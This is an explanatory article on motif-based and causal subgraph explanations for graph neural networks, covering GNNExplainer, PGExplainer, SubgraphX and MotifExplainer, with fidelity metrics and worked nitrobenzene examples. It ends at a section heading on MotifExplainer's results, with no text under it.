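# Motif-based and causal subgraph explanations for graph neural networks

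## Graph neural networks and what a subgraph explanation claims

A graph neural network (GNN) is a neural network that takes as input a graph, which is a set of nodes joined by edges. Molecules are the standard example, with atoms as nodes and bonds as edges. A chemist might train a GNN to output the probability that a molecule is mutagenic, meaning that it causes genetic mutations. To find out what produced this number, researchers run an explainer, a method that picks out part of the graph and presents it as the reason for the prediction. *A Survey on Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* (Kakkad, Jannu and colleagues, 2023) classifies nearly forty such methods. Motif-based and causal explainers restrict the choice in advance, either to patterns that a specialist would recognise or to parts with a causal or stable link to the prediction or the label.

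### From atoms to a prediction

Take nitrobenzene, a ring of six carbon atoms with a nitro group attached. The nitro group is one nitrogen bonded to two oxygens, and the nitrogen also bonds to one carbon of the ring. (Hydrogens can be left out here.) The network starts with a vector, a list of numbers, for each atom, and at first this vector encodes only the atom's own properties, such as its element. Then come several rounds of message passing, one per layer. Gilmer, Schoenholz and colleagues (2017), in *Neural Message Passing for Quantum Chemistry*, showed that many existing networks fit one pair of equations:

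$$m_v^{k+1} = \sum_{u \in N(v)} M_k(h_v^k, h_u^k, e_{uv}), \qquad h_v^{k+1} = U_k(h_v^k, m_v^{k+1})$$

Here $h_v^k$ is the vector of node $v$ after $k$ of $K$ steps, $N(v)$ is the set of its neighbours, and $e_{uv}$ describes the edge between $u$ and $v$ (a single or double bond, say). The function $M_k$ computes a message from each neighbour, and the function $U_k$ combines the sum of these messages with the node's old vector. Training sets the parameters of both functions.

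A version simple enough to run by hand shows the effect. Each atom has a vector of three counts (carbon, nitrogen, oxygen), each message is the neighbour's unchanged vector, and the update adds the messages to the atom's own vector. The nitrogen starts as (0, 1, 0). After one step its vector is (1, 1, 2), which counts the whole nitro group and the carbon attached to it. In the same step, that carbon goes from (1, 0, 0) to (3, 1, 0). The next carbon along the ring has no bond to the nitrogen, but after a second step its vector is (9, 1, 0), because the nitrogen count has reached it through the carbon between them.

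Real networks use learned, non-linear functions, but information still spreads one bond per layer. With three layers, a common depth in this literature, an oxygen's final vector depends on the nitrogen, the other oxygen and three of the six ring carbons, as well as the oxygen itself.

To classify the whole molecule, the network needs one output from many node vectors. Gilmer and colleagues call this step the readout:

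$$\hat{y} = R(\{h_v^K \mid v \in G\})$$

The atoms in a molecule have no inherent order, so $R$ must give the same result whatever order they are listed in. *Neural Message Passing with Edge Updates* (2018) notes that designers often ensure this by summing the atoms' vectors. A last layer can then turn the sum into class probabilities. In the example worked by hand, summing all nine atoms' vectors after one step gives (19, 4, 4). The nitrogen count is 4 even though the molecule has only one nitrogen, because that atom is also counted in the vectors of both oxygens and one ring carbon.

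An atom's final vector can contain information from other atoms, which makes it harder to identify the atoms responsible for a prediction. CAM, one of the methods in the survey by Kakkad and colleagues, scores each node by multiplying its final vector by the classifier's weights. In nitrobenzene, it could give a ring carbon a high score for information that came from the nitro group. Many explainers therefore weaken or cut edges at the input and rerun the network, so that the change carries through every layer.

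### What an explainer returns

An explanation subgraph is the set of nodes and edges that an explainer presents as the reason for a prediction. It usually starts as an edge mask, which gives every edge a weight from 0 to 1. The explainer multiplies each edge by its weight, and a cut-off then determines which edges are selected. Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues (2019), in *GNNExplainer*, introduced the best-known method of this kind, which searches freely for edges that preserve the prediction. The experimenter decides how much of the graph to show. Ying and colleagues set the size to 10 on real-world graphs, while Agarwal, Queen and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating explainability for graph neural networks*, kept the top 25% of nodes, features or edges.

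GNNExplainer is a post-hoc explainer, meaning that it explains a trained network without changing it. A self-explaining network builds the selection into the model. An extractor $g$ selects a subgraph and a classifier $f$ predicts from it, so the output is $f(g(G))$ and the subgraph $g(G)$ is also the explanation. Both parts train together on the prediction error. Writing about language models in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue that a claim that a model is "inherently interpretable" should be verified with the same tests as any post-hoc method. By that standard, the faithfulness of a self-explaining network needs testing even though its classifier receives only the extracted subgraph.

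Explaining why a network classified one molecule as mutagenic means identifying particular atoms in it, while explaining the mutagenic class as a whole requires a pattern that holds across many graphs. For node labels, Ying and colleagues sketched a way to build a class explanation from explanations of single predictions. They align the explanations of several nodes in a class with the explanation of a typical node and keep what they share. Most explainers cover only single predictions. PGExplainer, introduced in *Parameterized Explainer for Graph Neural Network* (2020), trains one small network across many graphs to produce the masks, but each mask still explains one prediction.

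### Sufficiency, necessity and fidelity

A subgraph explanation can make two claims. The subgraph is sufficient if keeping it alone preserves the prediction, and it is necessary if removing it changes the prediction. Fidelity scores put numbers on both. Write $f(G_i)_{y_i}$ for the probability that the network gives to its predicted class $y_i$ on graph $G_i$, $S_i$ for the explanation subgraph, and $G_i \setminus S_i$ for what remains without it. In the probability version set out by the survey *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* (2020), the averages over $N$ graphs are:

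$$\text{Fidelity}^- = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(f(G_i)_{y_i} - f(S_i)_{y_i}\big)$$

$$\text{Fidelity}^+ = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(f(G_i)_{y_i} - f(G_i \setminus S_i)_{y_i}\big)$$

Fidelity- measures sufficiency (lower is better), and Fidelity+ measures necessity (higher is better). The signs are easy to misread, and usage varies. Kakkad and colleagues call the sufficiency test "Fidelity", with no sign.

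Suppose a network gives a molecule a 0.92 probability of being mutagenic, and the explainer returns the nitro group as the explanation. The network outputs 0.90 when given only the nitro group and 0.30 when given the molecule without it. This is a good explanation by both fidelity measures. Fidelity- is 0.92 − 0.90 = 0.02, so keeping only the nitro group barely changes the prediction. Fidelity+ is 0.92 − 0.30 = 0.62, so removing it eliminates most of the predicted probability.

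An accuracy version of these metrics measures only whether the predicted class stays the same. With a threshold of 0.5, the same example gets perfect scores, a Fidelity− of 0 and a Fidelity+ of 1. If the predicted probability for the molecule without its nitro group had been 0.55, the accuracy version of Fidelity+ would have been 0, while the probability version would still have been 0.37.

An explanation can easily be sufficient without being necessary, and vice versa. If the molecule has a second nitro group, either group may be sufficient for the prediction, but neither is necessary because the other is still there. If the network responds only to a nitro group on a carbon ring, the nitro group is necessary but not sufficient. *Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2022) holds that a good explanation should be both. It measures this with the probability of sufficiency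 and the probability of necessity, which are the shares of graphs whose explanations pass each test.

Neither score means much without the size of the subgraph, since an explainer that always returned the whole molecule would get a perfect Fidelity- of 0. Fidelity is therefore usually reported with sparsity, the fraction of the graph left out of the explanation, and the 2020 survey recommends comparing methods at equal sparsity. A random baseline also helps, because it shows when a method does little better than random selection, as GNNExplainer does on Graph-SST2, a set of sentences turned into graphs. At 70% sparsity, the survey reports a Fidelity+ of 0.092 for random selection, 0.095 for GNNExplainer and 0.315 for SubgraphX, a method that returns whole subgraphs.

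Researchers still use both scores, but more cautiously. Deleting atoms can leave a graph unlike anything in the training data, so *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026) uses the scores only to compare methods under the same deletions. *AIMing for Standardised Explainability Evaluation in GNNs* (2026) samples many subgraphs that contain the explanation and checks whether the prediction holds on them, rather than testing the explanation alone.

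### Faithfulness and plausibility

Fidelity is a score meant to measure faithfulness, which is whether the explanation describes what the network relied on. Plausibility is whether the explanation agrees with what a human expert expects. Jacovi and Goldberg distinguished faithfulness from plausibility because many papers had confused them.

A network may learn to rely on bromine if most of the mutagenic molecules in its training set happen to contain a bromine atom as well as a nitro group. Deleting the bromine from a test molecule might then lower the output from 0.92 to 0.25, while deleting the nitro group barely changes it. An explainer that highlights the nitro group would seem plausible to chemists but would be wrong about the network. Highlighting the bromine would be faithful to the network, though implausible to chemists, and would lead someone to check the training data.

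Jacovi and Goldberg think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case of all. Their example is a judge who believes that an explanation reflects how a model arrived at its prediction about reoffending. They conclude that tests of faithfulness should not use human judgement or answers supplied by humans, since both measure plausibility. This is a problem for research on GNN explainers, which relies heavily on datasets with a known right answer. Agarwal and colleagues point out that a trained GNN may have learned an entirely different rationale from the recorded one, in which case the recorded answer can't show whether the explainer worked. *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* (2023) considers the extreme case of a classifier whose output ignores its input. Under the paper's definitions, that classifier is explainable for any task,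 even one that is not itself explainable, so an explainable network is no evidence of an explainable task. The paper also proves that if a classifier rarely errs and is itself explainable, then the task is explainable too, under a condition on the explanations. This result does not show that the network uses the same subgraph as a chemist would.

Faithfulness also comes in degrees. Any explanation short enough to read leaves something out, and Jacovi and Goldberg argue that the useful question is whether it is faithful enough for its purpose.

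### The recurring datasets

A motif is a small pattern of connections that recurs across graphs, such as a ring or a nitro group. In two of the three commonly used datasets, the makers added motifs that determine the label to a random base graph. The base graph comes from the Barabási–Albert (BA) model, which grows a network by adding nodes that are more likely to attach to well-connected ones.

**BA-2Motifs** consists of 1,000 graphs with an average of 25 nodes. Each graph has a five-node motif attached to its base, which is a "house" in half the graphs and a cycle in the other half. The network must classify each graph by its motif using only the connections, since every node has the same input value.

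**BA-Shapes** is a single 700-node graph made by attaching 80 five-node houses to a 300-node base and adding some random edges as noise. The task is to classify each node as the top, middle or bottom of a house, or as part of the base.

**MUTAG**, which some papers call **Mutagenicity**, contains 4,337 molecules labelled by their mutagenic effect on the bacterium *Salmonella typhimurium*. The molecules contain no planted motif, so researchers treat chemical groups with a known link to mutagenicity, chiefly nitro (NO₂) and amino (NH₂), as the correct explanation.

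Descriptions of these datasets are inconsistent. The PGExplainer paper, which introduced BA-2Motifs, gives its size as 800 graphs in the text and 1,000 in the table. *MotifExplainer* (2022) repeats the figure of 800, while *Relevant Walk Search for Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (2026) trains and tests on 1,000. *DAG Matters! GFlowNets Enhanced Explainer For Graph Neural Networks* (2023) uses both names for the same set of 4,337 molecules.

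A more serious problem is that papers disagree about the correct explanation on MUTAG, so the same highlighted carbon ring can count as a success in one paper and a mistake in another. Ying and colleagues credited GNNExplainer with correctly finding the ring along with the NO₂ and NH₂ groups. A year later, the PGExplainer paper pointed out that carbon rings occur in both mutagenic and non-mutagenic molecules, reclassified them as background, and faulted GNNExplainer for including them. Agarwal and colleagues changed the dataset itself, keeping only the 1,768 molecules whose labels match the presence or absence of five chosen groups.

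### Free or restricted

An explainer that may return any subgraph can, in principle, return whatever parts of the molecule the prediction depends on, even half a ring and an oxygen at the far end. But a chemist may not know what to make of that explanation. Ying and colleagues already recognized this problem. They observed that an explanation need not be connected when a readout pools all the nodes, and they suggested keeping only the largest connected piece where chemistry leads one to expect a functional group.

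Methods such as MotifExplainer go further and build explanations from whole motifs. These explanations are easier to recognise, but if the network relied on half a ring, they cannot represent that accurately. Causal methods restrict the choice of subgraph differently. Some look for a subgraph whose removal or retention changes the network's output. Others train the network to rely on a subgraph whose link to the label stays the same when the rest of the graph changes. In the earlier example, this would mean training the network not to rely on the bromine, before any explanation is generated. The dispute is over whether an explainer should be free to return any subgraph that accounts for the prediction, or only one that is recognisable or causal.

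## First view: search freely for the edges that preserve the prediction

The argument for free search is that an explanation should be faithful to the network. If a network relies on two bonds at opposite ends of a molecule, an explainer that can only return functional groups will return a functional group instead, which is roughly what a chemist would expect to see. Supporters of free search would rather see the two bonds, even if they look odd as an explanation.

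He and Mishne (2025) recall in *Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients* that some explainers for image classifiers behave much like outline detectors, so a highlighted picture can look convincing and still mislead. The same caution applies to highlighted subgraphs. Ying and colleagues point out that a user can add domain rules to GNNExplainer's free search as extra penalties. These restrictions are optional, and the user can remove them.

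### GNNExplainer, step by step

Ying and colleagues begin with mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. They look for the subgraph $G_S$, with node features $X_S$, that maximises

$$MI(Y,(G_S,X_S)) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid G=G_S,\, X=X_S)$$

Here $Y$ is the predicted label and $H$ is entropy, the uncertainty of a probability distribution. The network is already trained, so $H(Y)$ is fixed, and the task is to find a subgraph within a size limit that makes the network's prediction as certain as possible.

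Taken literally, this objective would give an equally good score to a subgraph that made the network confident of the opposite class, because outputs of 0.9 and 0.1 for "mutagenic" have the same entropy. The version that Ying and colleagues run instead uses cross-entropy, which here is the negative logarithm of the predicted class's probability, so a subgraph scores well only if it makes the network confident of that class.

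The next obstacle is the number of candidates. Nitrobenzene has nine bonds (again without hydrogens) and therefore 512 possible sets of bonds, while a molecule with 30 bonds has more than a billion. GNNExplainer avoids enumerating them by searching over edge masks, which give each edge a weight $\omega_{ij}$ that gradient descent can adjust smoothly. The justification treats $\omega_{ij}$ as the probability that an edge is present, independently of the other edges. Running the network once on the averaged graph, rather than on many sampled graphs, would give a valid bound if the network were convex. Ying and colleagues concede that it isn't, and rely on their observation that the search often ends in a good local minimum anyway.

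Two penalties complete the loss. In the form that He and Mishne give for common implementations, the explainer minimises

$$-\log P(\hat{y} \mid \Omega) \;+\; \alpha \sum_{(i,j)} \omega_{ij} \;+\; \beta H(\Omega)$$

$$H(\Omega) = -\frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{(i,j)} \big[\omega_{ij}\log \omega_{ij} + (1-\omega_{ij})\log(1-\omega_{ij})\big]$$

where $\Omega$ is the whole mask and $|E|$ the number of edges. The $\alpha$ term charges for every edge kept. The $\beta$ term is largest when weights sit at 0.5 and vanishes when they reach 0 or 1, so it pushes the mask towards a clear yes or no on each edge.

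Even with a small coefficient, the size penalty can determine which edges the explanation keeps. Suppose the network gives nitrobenzene a 0.92 probability of being mutagenic, and 0.90 when only the two nitrogen–oxygen bonds remain. With $\alpha = 0.005$, the value that Ying and colleagues use, keeping all nine bonds gives a loss of 0.083 for the prediction plus 0.045 for size, or 0.128. Keeping only the two bonds gives 0.105 plus 0.010, or 0.115, so the search selects the nitro group. With $\alpha = 0.001$, the totals are 0.092 and 0.107, so the search selects the whole molecule.

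For each graph, the search starts from new random weights that average about 0.5 and runs for 100 to 300 passes of gradient descent. GNNExplainer can also learn a mask over node features. To hide a feature, it substitutes values drawn from the data rather than zero, because a value near zero may be informative.

Ying and colleagues tested GNNExplainer on synthetic node-classification tasks, counting an explanation as accurate if it gave high weights to the edges of the planted motif. This measure doesn't show whether the network actually used that motif. GNNExplainer beat a gradient method and an attention method by 17.1% on average. Its largest lead, 43.0%, came on Tree-Grid, a binary tree with 80 three-by-three grids attached. Later comparisons have been less favorable, and He and Mishne note that simple gradient maps are consistently a strong baseline and often outperform more sophisticated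 explainers.

### PGExplainer and the shared mask predictor

Starting from scratch for every graph is slow, and nothing learned about one molecule helps with the next. PGExplainer trains a shared network that applies what it has learned to new molecules, producing a mask for each without a new search. It also aims for nearly all-or-nothing masks, whereas GNNExplainer optimises soft ones. To train on yes-or-no choices, PGExplainer uses the reparameterization trick, which rewrites a random draw as a smooth function of the parameters and independent noise so that gradients can pass through it.

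PGExplainer still scores edges one by one and can select any of them. Because it applies the same set of rules to every graph, its explanations are somewhat less tailored to individual cases.

### SubgraphX and connected subgraphs

The mildest restriction is to require that the explanation be connected. Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *On Explainability of Graph Neural Networks via Subgraph Explorations*, argue that disconnected nodes are hard to understand, and their method, SubgraphX, considers only connected subgraphs. It has no list of motifs, so half a ring is still a valid explanation.

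SubgraphX explores the candidates with Monte Carlo tree search, a method that builds a tree of options and spends most of its effort on the promising branches. The root of the tree is the whole graph. Each step down prunes nodes and leaves a smaller connected subgraph, until the subgraph is small enough to serve as an explanation. At each step the search picks the pruning action $a$ with the highest value of

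$$Q(a) + \lambda R(a)\frac{\sqrt{\sum_k C(a_k)}}{1 + C(a)}$$

$Q(a)$ is the average score of the final subgraphs reached through action $a$ so far, $R(a)$ is the score of the subgraph that the action produces immediately, and $C(a)$ is the number of times the search has chosen the action. The constant $\lambda$ sets how much the search explores. With $\lambda = 1$, nine visits in total and an immediate score of 0.4, the second term is 0.6 for an action tried once and 0.13 for an action tried eight times. The search tries many different actions at first, then returns to the branches that scored well as the averages begin to dominate. The explanation is the best-scoring small subgraph found.

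The score is a Shapley value, which comes from cooperative game theory and divides a group's winnings fairly among its members. The candidate subgraph $G_i$ counts as one player and every other node as another, and the "winnings" are the network's output $f$. The Shapley value averages what the subgraph adds to every possible coalition $S$ of the other players:

$$\phi(G_i) = \sum_{S \subseteq P \setminus \{G_i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|P|-|S|-1)!}{|P|!}\,\big[f(S \cup \{G_i\}) - f(S)\big]$$

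with $P$ the set of all players. Take a molecule with a nitro group and a bromine atom, and suppose that no other atom affects the output. The network outputs 0.10 with neither present, 0.90 with either one alone and 0.92 with both. The nitro group adds 0.80 when the bromine is absent but only 0.02 when it is there. Its Shapley value is the average, 0.41. A test that only removed the nitro group would have rated it nearly worthless.

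An exact calculation would require evaluating every coalition, so Yuan and colleagues sample coalitions and include only nodes close enough to exchange messages with the subgraph. In a three-layer network, these are the nodes within three steps.

Requiring a connected subgraph can still force irrelevant atoms into the explanation. If a ring carries two nitro groups on opposite sides, any connected subgraph that contains both must also contain at least four ring carbons, whether or not they affect the network's prediction.

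### Scattered edges and changing answers

The mask loss does not reward the selected edges for being connected. When the network labels a single node, explanations tend to be connected anyway, because an edge with no path to that node can't influence its label. In graph classification, the selected edges may lie anywhere in the graph. Keeping only the largest connected piece makes the explanation easier to read but can make it wrong. If the prediction depended on two separate nitro groups, for example, this step would delete one of them.

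A more damaging problem is that the same explainer can produce different explanations for the same trained network and graph. Zhao and Zhang (2022), in *Towards Faithful and Consistent Explanations for Graph Neural Networks*, show this with a film review that the network labelled positive. The reviewer concedes that the film won't win any Academy Awards but expects it to win some hearts. In one run GNNExplainer highlighted "definitely win some hearts", and in another "win academy awards", which comes from the negative part of the sentence.

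To measure the problem, Zhao and Zhang ran each explainer five times and compared the highest-weighted edges. On Tree-Grid, the average distance between GNNExplainer's top six edges in different runs was 4.39. The average for the single top edge on MUTAG was 1.12, which is more than one, so the measure presumably counts both the edge that dropped out and the edge that replaced it. If so, the maximum for six edges is 12, and about two of the six change from run to run. PGExplainer was more consistent on Tree-Grid, at 1.38, but its average reached 3.42 on MUTAG.

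Zhao and Zhang trace the instability to the objective. Many subgraphs can preserve the same prediction, and the loss does not favor one that works in the same way as the full graph. Some preserve it only because they are out-of-distribution inputs on which the output is unreliable. Defenders can partly answer this by pointing out that a molecule with two nitro groups contains two sufficient reasons, so an explainer that alternates between them is right each time. But a reader who sees only one run can't know there was an alternative, and this defence doesn't help with the Academy Awards case.

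Cvetković and Mitrović Dankulov (2026), in *Assessing the explainability of Graph Neural Networks in random graphs classification task*, found that GNNExplainer's explanations also depend heavily on how the classifier was set up. They trained three types of GNN, each with one to four layers, to tell purely random graphs from Barabási–Albert graphs, all with 300 nodes. A second task used randomised copies of four real networks, with 300 copies per network in three classes. Each node had four features: its number of links (degree), the average degree of its neighbours, how densely those neighbours connect to each other, and how deep the node sits in the well-connected core. Every classifier reached 100% accuracy. The researchers then retrained the classifiers with a new random seed or a different embedding size and used GNNExplainer again to identify which features mattered.

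The ranking of features changed with the architecture, the number of layers, the embedding size and the seed. The authors call the differences between seeds "quite extreme" in some cases. Degree was often not the top feature in the first task, although the two kinds of graph differ mainly in their degree distributions.

These results are weaker evidence against GNNExplainer than they might seem. They concern masks over node features, not edges. Each new seed also retrained the classifier, so two equally accurate networks may have learned to use different features, and a faithful explainer should then give different answers. The paper acknowledges that it can't determine whether the explainer or the classifier was unstable. The expectation about degree is also an unreliable test. Both kinds of graph have the same average number of links per node, and the classifiers average over nodes, so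 the neighbours' degree could easily be more useful to a network. The study does show that the result of one GNNExplainer run can't be read as a fact about the graphs rather than about one trained network.

A related worry is that small changes to the input may change the explanation. In *Probing GNN Explainers*, Agarwal, Zitnik and Lakkaraju (2021) call an explanation stable if it stays nearly the same when a node's features are slightly altered or a few of its edges are rewired without changing the prediction. They prove upper limits on the instability of several methods. For GraphMASK, a relative of PGExplainer that masks edges separately in each layer, the limit grows with the size of the weights and with how far the alteration moves the node embeddings. These limits bound only the worst case. Faithfulness was also a problem in their experiments on nine real datasets, where randomly chosen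 edges sometimes matched or beat the explainers' choices. He and Mishne also cite *Graph neural network explanations are fragile* (2024), in which Li and colleagues found that explanations break down under adversarial attacks, which are changes chosen to disrupt them.

### What the mask search computes

He and Mishne found that GNNExplainer's optimisation often reduces to following the sign of the edge gradient, which is the rate at which the network's output for a class changes as the weight of an edge changes. If the gradient for the predicted class is positive at every weight from 0 to 1, strengthening the edge always raises that class's output, so the best mask weight is 1; if the gradient is always negative, the best weight is 0.

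Suppose a one-layer network predicts whether a node has more red or more blue neighbours by subtracting the blue count from the red count. For a node with three red neighbours, two blue and several grey, the score is 1, which corresponds to a 0.73 probability of "red". GNNExplainer keeps the three red edges and drops the rest, which raises the score to 3 and the probability to 0.95. The mask preserves the prediction but also removes the evidence against it, so the explanation doesn't distinguish the blue edges, which lowered the score, from the grey ones, which had no effect on it.

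He and Mishne trained a network on this kind of task, with 2,000 nodes per graph, and compared GNNExplainer's masks with a rule that gives an edge 1 if its gradient is above a tiny threshold and 0 otherwise. The average cosine similarity was 0.998, where 1 means identical up to scale. To recover the missing counter-evidence, they ran the explainer again for the opposite class and subtracted the second mask from the first. The result had a similarity of 0.974 with the raw gradients. On a harder task, where a four-layer network predicts how many steps separate a node from the nearest infected one, the similarity between GNNExplainer's masks and the rule was still 0.847.

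This may help explain why the results change with the random seed. If the search pushes the weight of every helpful edge towards 1, whether the edge helps a lot or a little, then the order among those edges can depend on their initial weights.

The theory is weakest for graph classification, the task that matters most for molecules. It covers mainly linear networks with two classes and considers one edge at a time. When He and Mishne varied the edge weights in graph classifiers from 0 to 1, almost all the gradients changed sign, which violates the condition. They still observed similar masks and suggest that the penalties are the reason, but they don't prove this. They leave methods like PGExplainer to future work.

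### Steadier masks without a list of motifs

Defenders of free search reply that instability is a flaw in the loss, which can be fixed without specifying which shapes the explainer should return. Zhao and Zhang require the subgraph to resemble the full graph in its embeddings inside the network as well as in its output. They group embeddings from many graphs in the dataset into about 20 clusters, use the cluster centres as anchors, and describe any embedding by its distances to the anchors. The added loss term is the squared difference between the full graph's distances and the subgraph's, summed over the layers. This term penalizes a subgraph that produces the right label through different internal representations. A simpler variant compares the embeddings directly, and *Faithful and Consistent Graph Neural Network Explanations with Rationale Alignment* (Zhao, Luo and colleagues, 2023) adds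 versions based on Gaussian mixtures and on a learned estimate of mutual information.

The table gives Zhao and Zhang's results without and with the anchor version. Distance is how much the top six edges differ between runs, on average. AUROC is the percent chance that an edge in the accepted answer gets a higher weight than an edge outside it.

| Explainer and dataset | Distance without | Distance with | AUROC without | AUROC with |
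|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNNExplainer, Tree-Grid | 4.39 | 2.21 | 86.2 | 92.4 |
| PGExplainer, Tree-Grid | 1.38 | 0.13 | 92.7 | 94.7 |
| GNNExplainer, MUTAG | 4.78 | 3.95 | 74.9 | 78.9 |
| PGExplainer, MUTAG | 3.42 | 1.86 | 83.7 | 94.5 |

On Tree-Grid, alignment nearly eliminates PGExplainer's instability and halves GNNExplainer's. Some of GNNExplainer's remaining instability is only in how it ranks the edges. With alignment, its distance is 0.72 for the top edge but 0.53 for the top four, so the runs agree better on which four edges matter than on which comes first. On MUTAG, a dataset of real molecules, about two of GNNExplainer's six edges still change between runs.

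Zhao and Zhang's most interesting test for this view used a deliberately biased network. The label was the type of motif (cycle, house or grid), but in the training set each motif usually came with a particular base graph. The network scored 0.994 on test graphs with the same bias and 0.765 on graphs without it, so it had learned to rely on the base. Free search is supposed to reveal this kind of reliance, but ordinary PGExplainer missed it and still highlighted the motif, with an AUROC of 0.748. With alignment the AUROC fell to 0.266, meaning that base edges usually outranked motif edges. The aligned version may understate the motif's role somewhat, since a network that still scores 0.765 on unbiased graphs with three classes must be using the motif a good deal.

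A simpler option is to run the explainer with several seeds and average the masks. This should help when the runs scatter around a single answer. When there are two good answers, such as two nitro groups, each would get a middling weight. The average would then match no single run, though it would show the reader both groups. Averaging can't correct an error that every run shares, such as dropping the evidence against the prediction.

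One could also skip the search and use the edge gradients directly. They don't depend on a random starting point, and they keep the sign and size that the mask discards. But Agarwal and colleagues found in *Probing GNN Explainers* that gradient methods score poorly on faithfulness and on stability under small input changes.

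## Second view: build explanations only from recognisable motifs

Even a perfectly stable mask can highlight bonds that mean nothing to a chemist. Supporters of motif-based explanation therefore restrict the explainer's choices in advance to rings and functional groups, because chemists reason in terms of these. They are small groups of atoms that behave in similar ways wherever they occur.

*MotifExplainer* gives a practical example from fragment-based drug discovery, where chemists develop drugs from a library of small molecular pieces. They can add a whole ring to the library but have no use for half of one. Recurring units also make explanations comparable. An explainer that can return any subgraph could produce 100 different shapes for 100 mutagenic molecules. If it chooses motifs from a fixed list, a chemist can count how many of the explanations contain a nitro group.

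The restriction also makes the search much smaller. MotifExplainer's general rule divides nitrobenzene into four motifs, which leaves 16 possible explanations instead of 512. The MUTAG dataset yields just 148 distinct motifs.

### Where the list of motifs comes from

For molecules, the list often comes from chemical cutting rules. RECAP (retrosynthetic combinatorial analysis procedure, 1998) and BRICS (2008) each specify which bonds software may break to produce fragments. Retrosynthesis means working backwards from a molecule to simpler ones that a chemist could join to make it, so RECAP cuts bonds that chemists know how to form. *MAGE* (Yu and Gao, 2024) uses a simpler rule that cuts "bridge bonds", such as the one between the ring and the nitro group in nitrobenzene.

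Social networks have no equivalent of BRICS, so *MotifExplainer* proposes a general rule for such graphs: extract every cycle, merge cycles that share more than two nodes, and treat each remaining edge as a motif. Naphthalene's two carbon rings share exactly two atoms, so they stay separate. The rule requires no knowledge of chemistry, but it can split functional groups. For example, it divides nitrobenzene into the ring, the carbon–nitrogen bond and two separate nitrogen–oxygen bonds.

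The paper recommends RECAP or BRICS for molecules, but the 148 motifs it reports for MUTAG come from the cycle rule. Its explainer can therefore find a nitro group only by selecting the group's bonds one by one, and it could keep one bond and drop the other. The paper presents this as a strength because the explainer can discover groups that nobody listed. But it also means many of the supposedly recognisable units are individual bonds.

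*GNNAnatomy* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses graphlets, which are all the possible connected patterns of a given size. It includes the 29 patterns with three to five nodes but leaves out six-node patterns, because they would add 112 more, too many for a person to tell apart. A benzene ring has six atoms, so none of the included patterns can show it whole.

### MotifExplainer on nitrobenzene

MotifExplainer splits the trained network into a feature extractor $\Psi$, which turns a graph into one vector, and a classifier $\xi$, which turns that vector into a prediction. It then learns to weight the motifs so that their weighted average leads to the same prediction as the whole graph. If the graph has the embedding $h = \Psi(G)$ and its $t$ motifs have the embeddings $m_1, \dots, m_t$, the steps in *MotifExplainer* are:

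$$s_j = m_j^{\top} W h, \qquad \alpha_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_{k=1}^{t} e^{s_k}}, \qquad h' = \sum_{j=1}^{t} \alpha_j m_j, \qquad y' = \xi(h')$$

The score $s_j$ compares a motif with the whole graph, and $\alpha_j$ is the motif's attention weight. Training changes only the matrix $W$.

The counting network from the first section can illustrate these steps. After one round of message passing, each atom's vector counts the carbons, nitrogens and oxygens among that atom and its neighbours. MotifExplainer's experiments on molecules average the atoms' vectors instead of summing them, which gives (2.11, 0.44, 0.44) for nitrobenzene. Suppose the classifier uses only the oxygen entry $o$ and outputs a mutagenic probability of $1/(1+e^{-(10o-2)})$, which is 0.92 for nitrobenzene.

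Each motif now goes through the network alone:

| Motif | Embedding (carbon, nitrogen, oxygen) |
|---|---|
| Carbon ring | (3, 0, 0) |
| Carbon–nitrogen bond | (1, 1, 0) |
| Each nitrogen–oxygen bond | (0, 1, 1) |

If $W$ starts as the identity matrix, the scores are 6.33 for the ring, 2.56 for the carbon–nitrogen bond and 0.89 for each nitrogen–oxygen bond. The ring gets 97% of the weight, so the average contains almost no oxygen and the classifier outputs 0.13. Training then adjusts $W$ to bring this output closer to 0.92.

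To reach exactly 0.92, the weighted average needs an oxygen entry of 0.44. Only the nitrogen–oxygen bonds contribute oxygen, so each must have a weight of 0.22. The remaining 0.56 can go to the ring and the carbon–nitrogen bond in any proportion, because neither affects the output.

In the last step, MotifExplainer keeps the motifs whose weight exceeds $\sigma/t$, where the user sets $\sigma$. The average weight is always $1/t$, so $\sigma = 1$ keeps the motifs with above-average weight. With four motifs, this threshold is 0.25. Neither nitrogen–oxygen bond exceeds it, and at least one of the other two motifs must. The explanation therefore contains no oxygen, even though the network responds only to oxygen and the explainer reproduced its prediction perfectly.

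### What the attention weights measure

This happens because MotifExplainer embeds each motif outside its context. An isolated nitrogen–oxygen bond has a higher concentration of oxygen than the whole molecule, so a small weight on the bond is enough to reproduce the prediction. The attention weight is the motif's share of a mixture that reproduces the output, not its influence on the output. A better list of motifs wouldn't solve the problem. If the list contained only the ring and the complete nitro group, an exact match would require weights of 0.67 for the ring and 0.33 for the nitro group, and the threshold of 0.5 would again select the ring.

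Isolating part of a molecule can also destroy the pattern the network responds to. If the network responds to a nitro group only when the group is attached to a carbon ring, testing the group and the ring separately will not reveal this. A lone bond is also an out-of-distribution input for a network trained on whole molecules.

The nitrobenzene example can't show how often such failures occur. In practice MotifExplainer learns one $W$ from many molecules and uses embeddings of 64 numbers, which may produce more sensible weights. A fidelity test would also catch this failure, since the network outputs only 0.12 for the ring alone.

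*MotifExplainer* is inconsistent about what the weighted average should reproduce. Its algorithm lists the dataset's labels as an input and appears to use them in the loss, but its equations and a figure caption give the target as the network's own prediction. The corresponding loss in MAGE, also by Yu and Gao, compares two predictions. *MotifExplainer* therefore very probably uses the network's prediction, though only the code could confirm what was used in the experiments.

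An explainer trained on labels would partly explain the dataset instead of the network. Suppose the network wrongly gives a harmless molecule a 0.92 probability of being mutagenic. Training on the correct label would favour motifs that lower the output, which would hide the cause of the mistake. Explanations of correct predictions would also change. In the nitrobenzene example, a target of 1 instead of 0.92 would push the nitrogen–oxygen bonds towards a weight of 0.5 each, and the threshold would select them. On real datasets, the paper studies only graphs that the network classified correctly, so its results can't show how the explainer handles misclassified ones.

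### MotifExplainer's results

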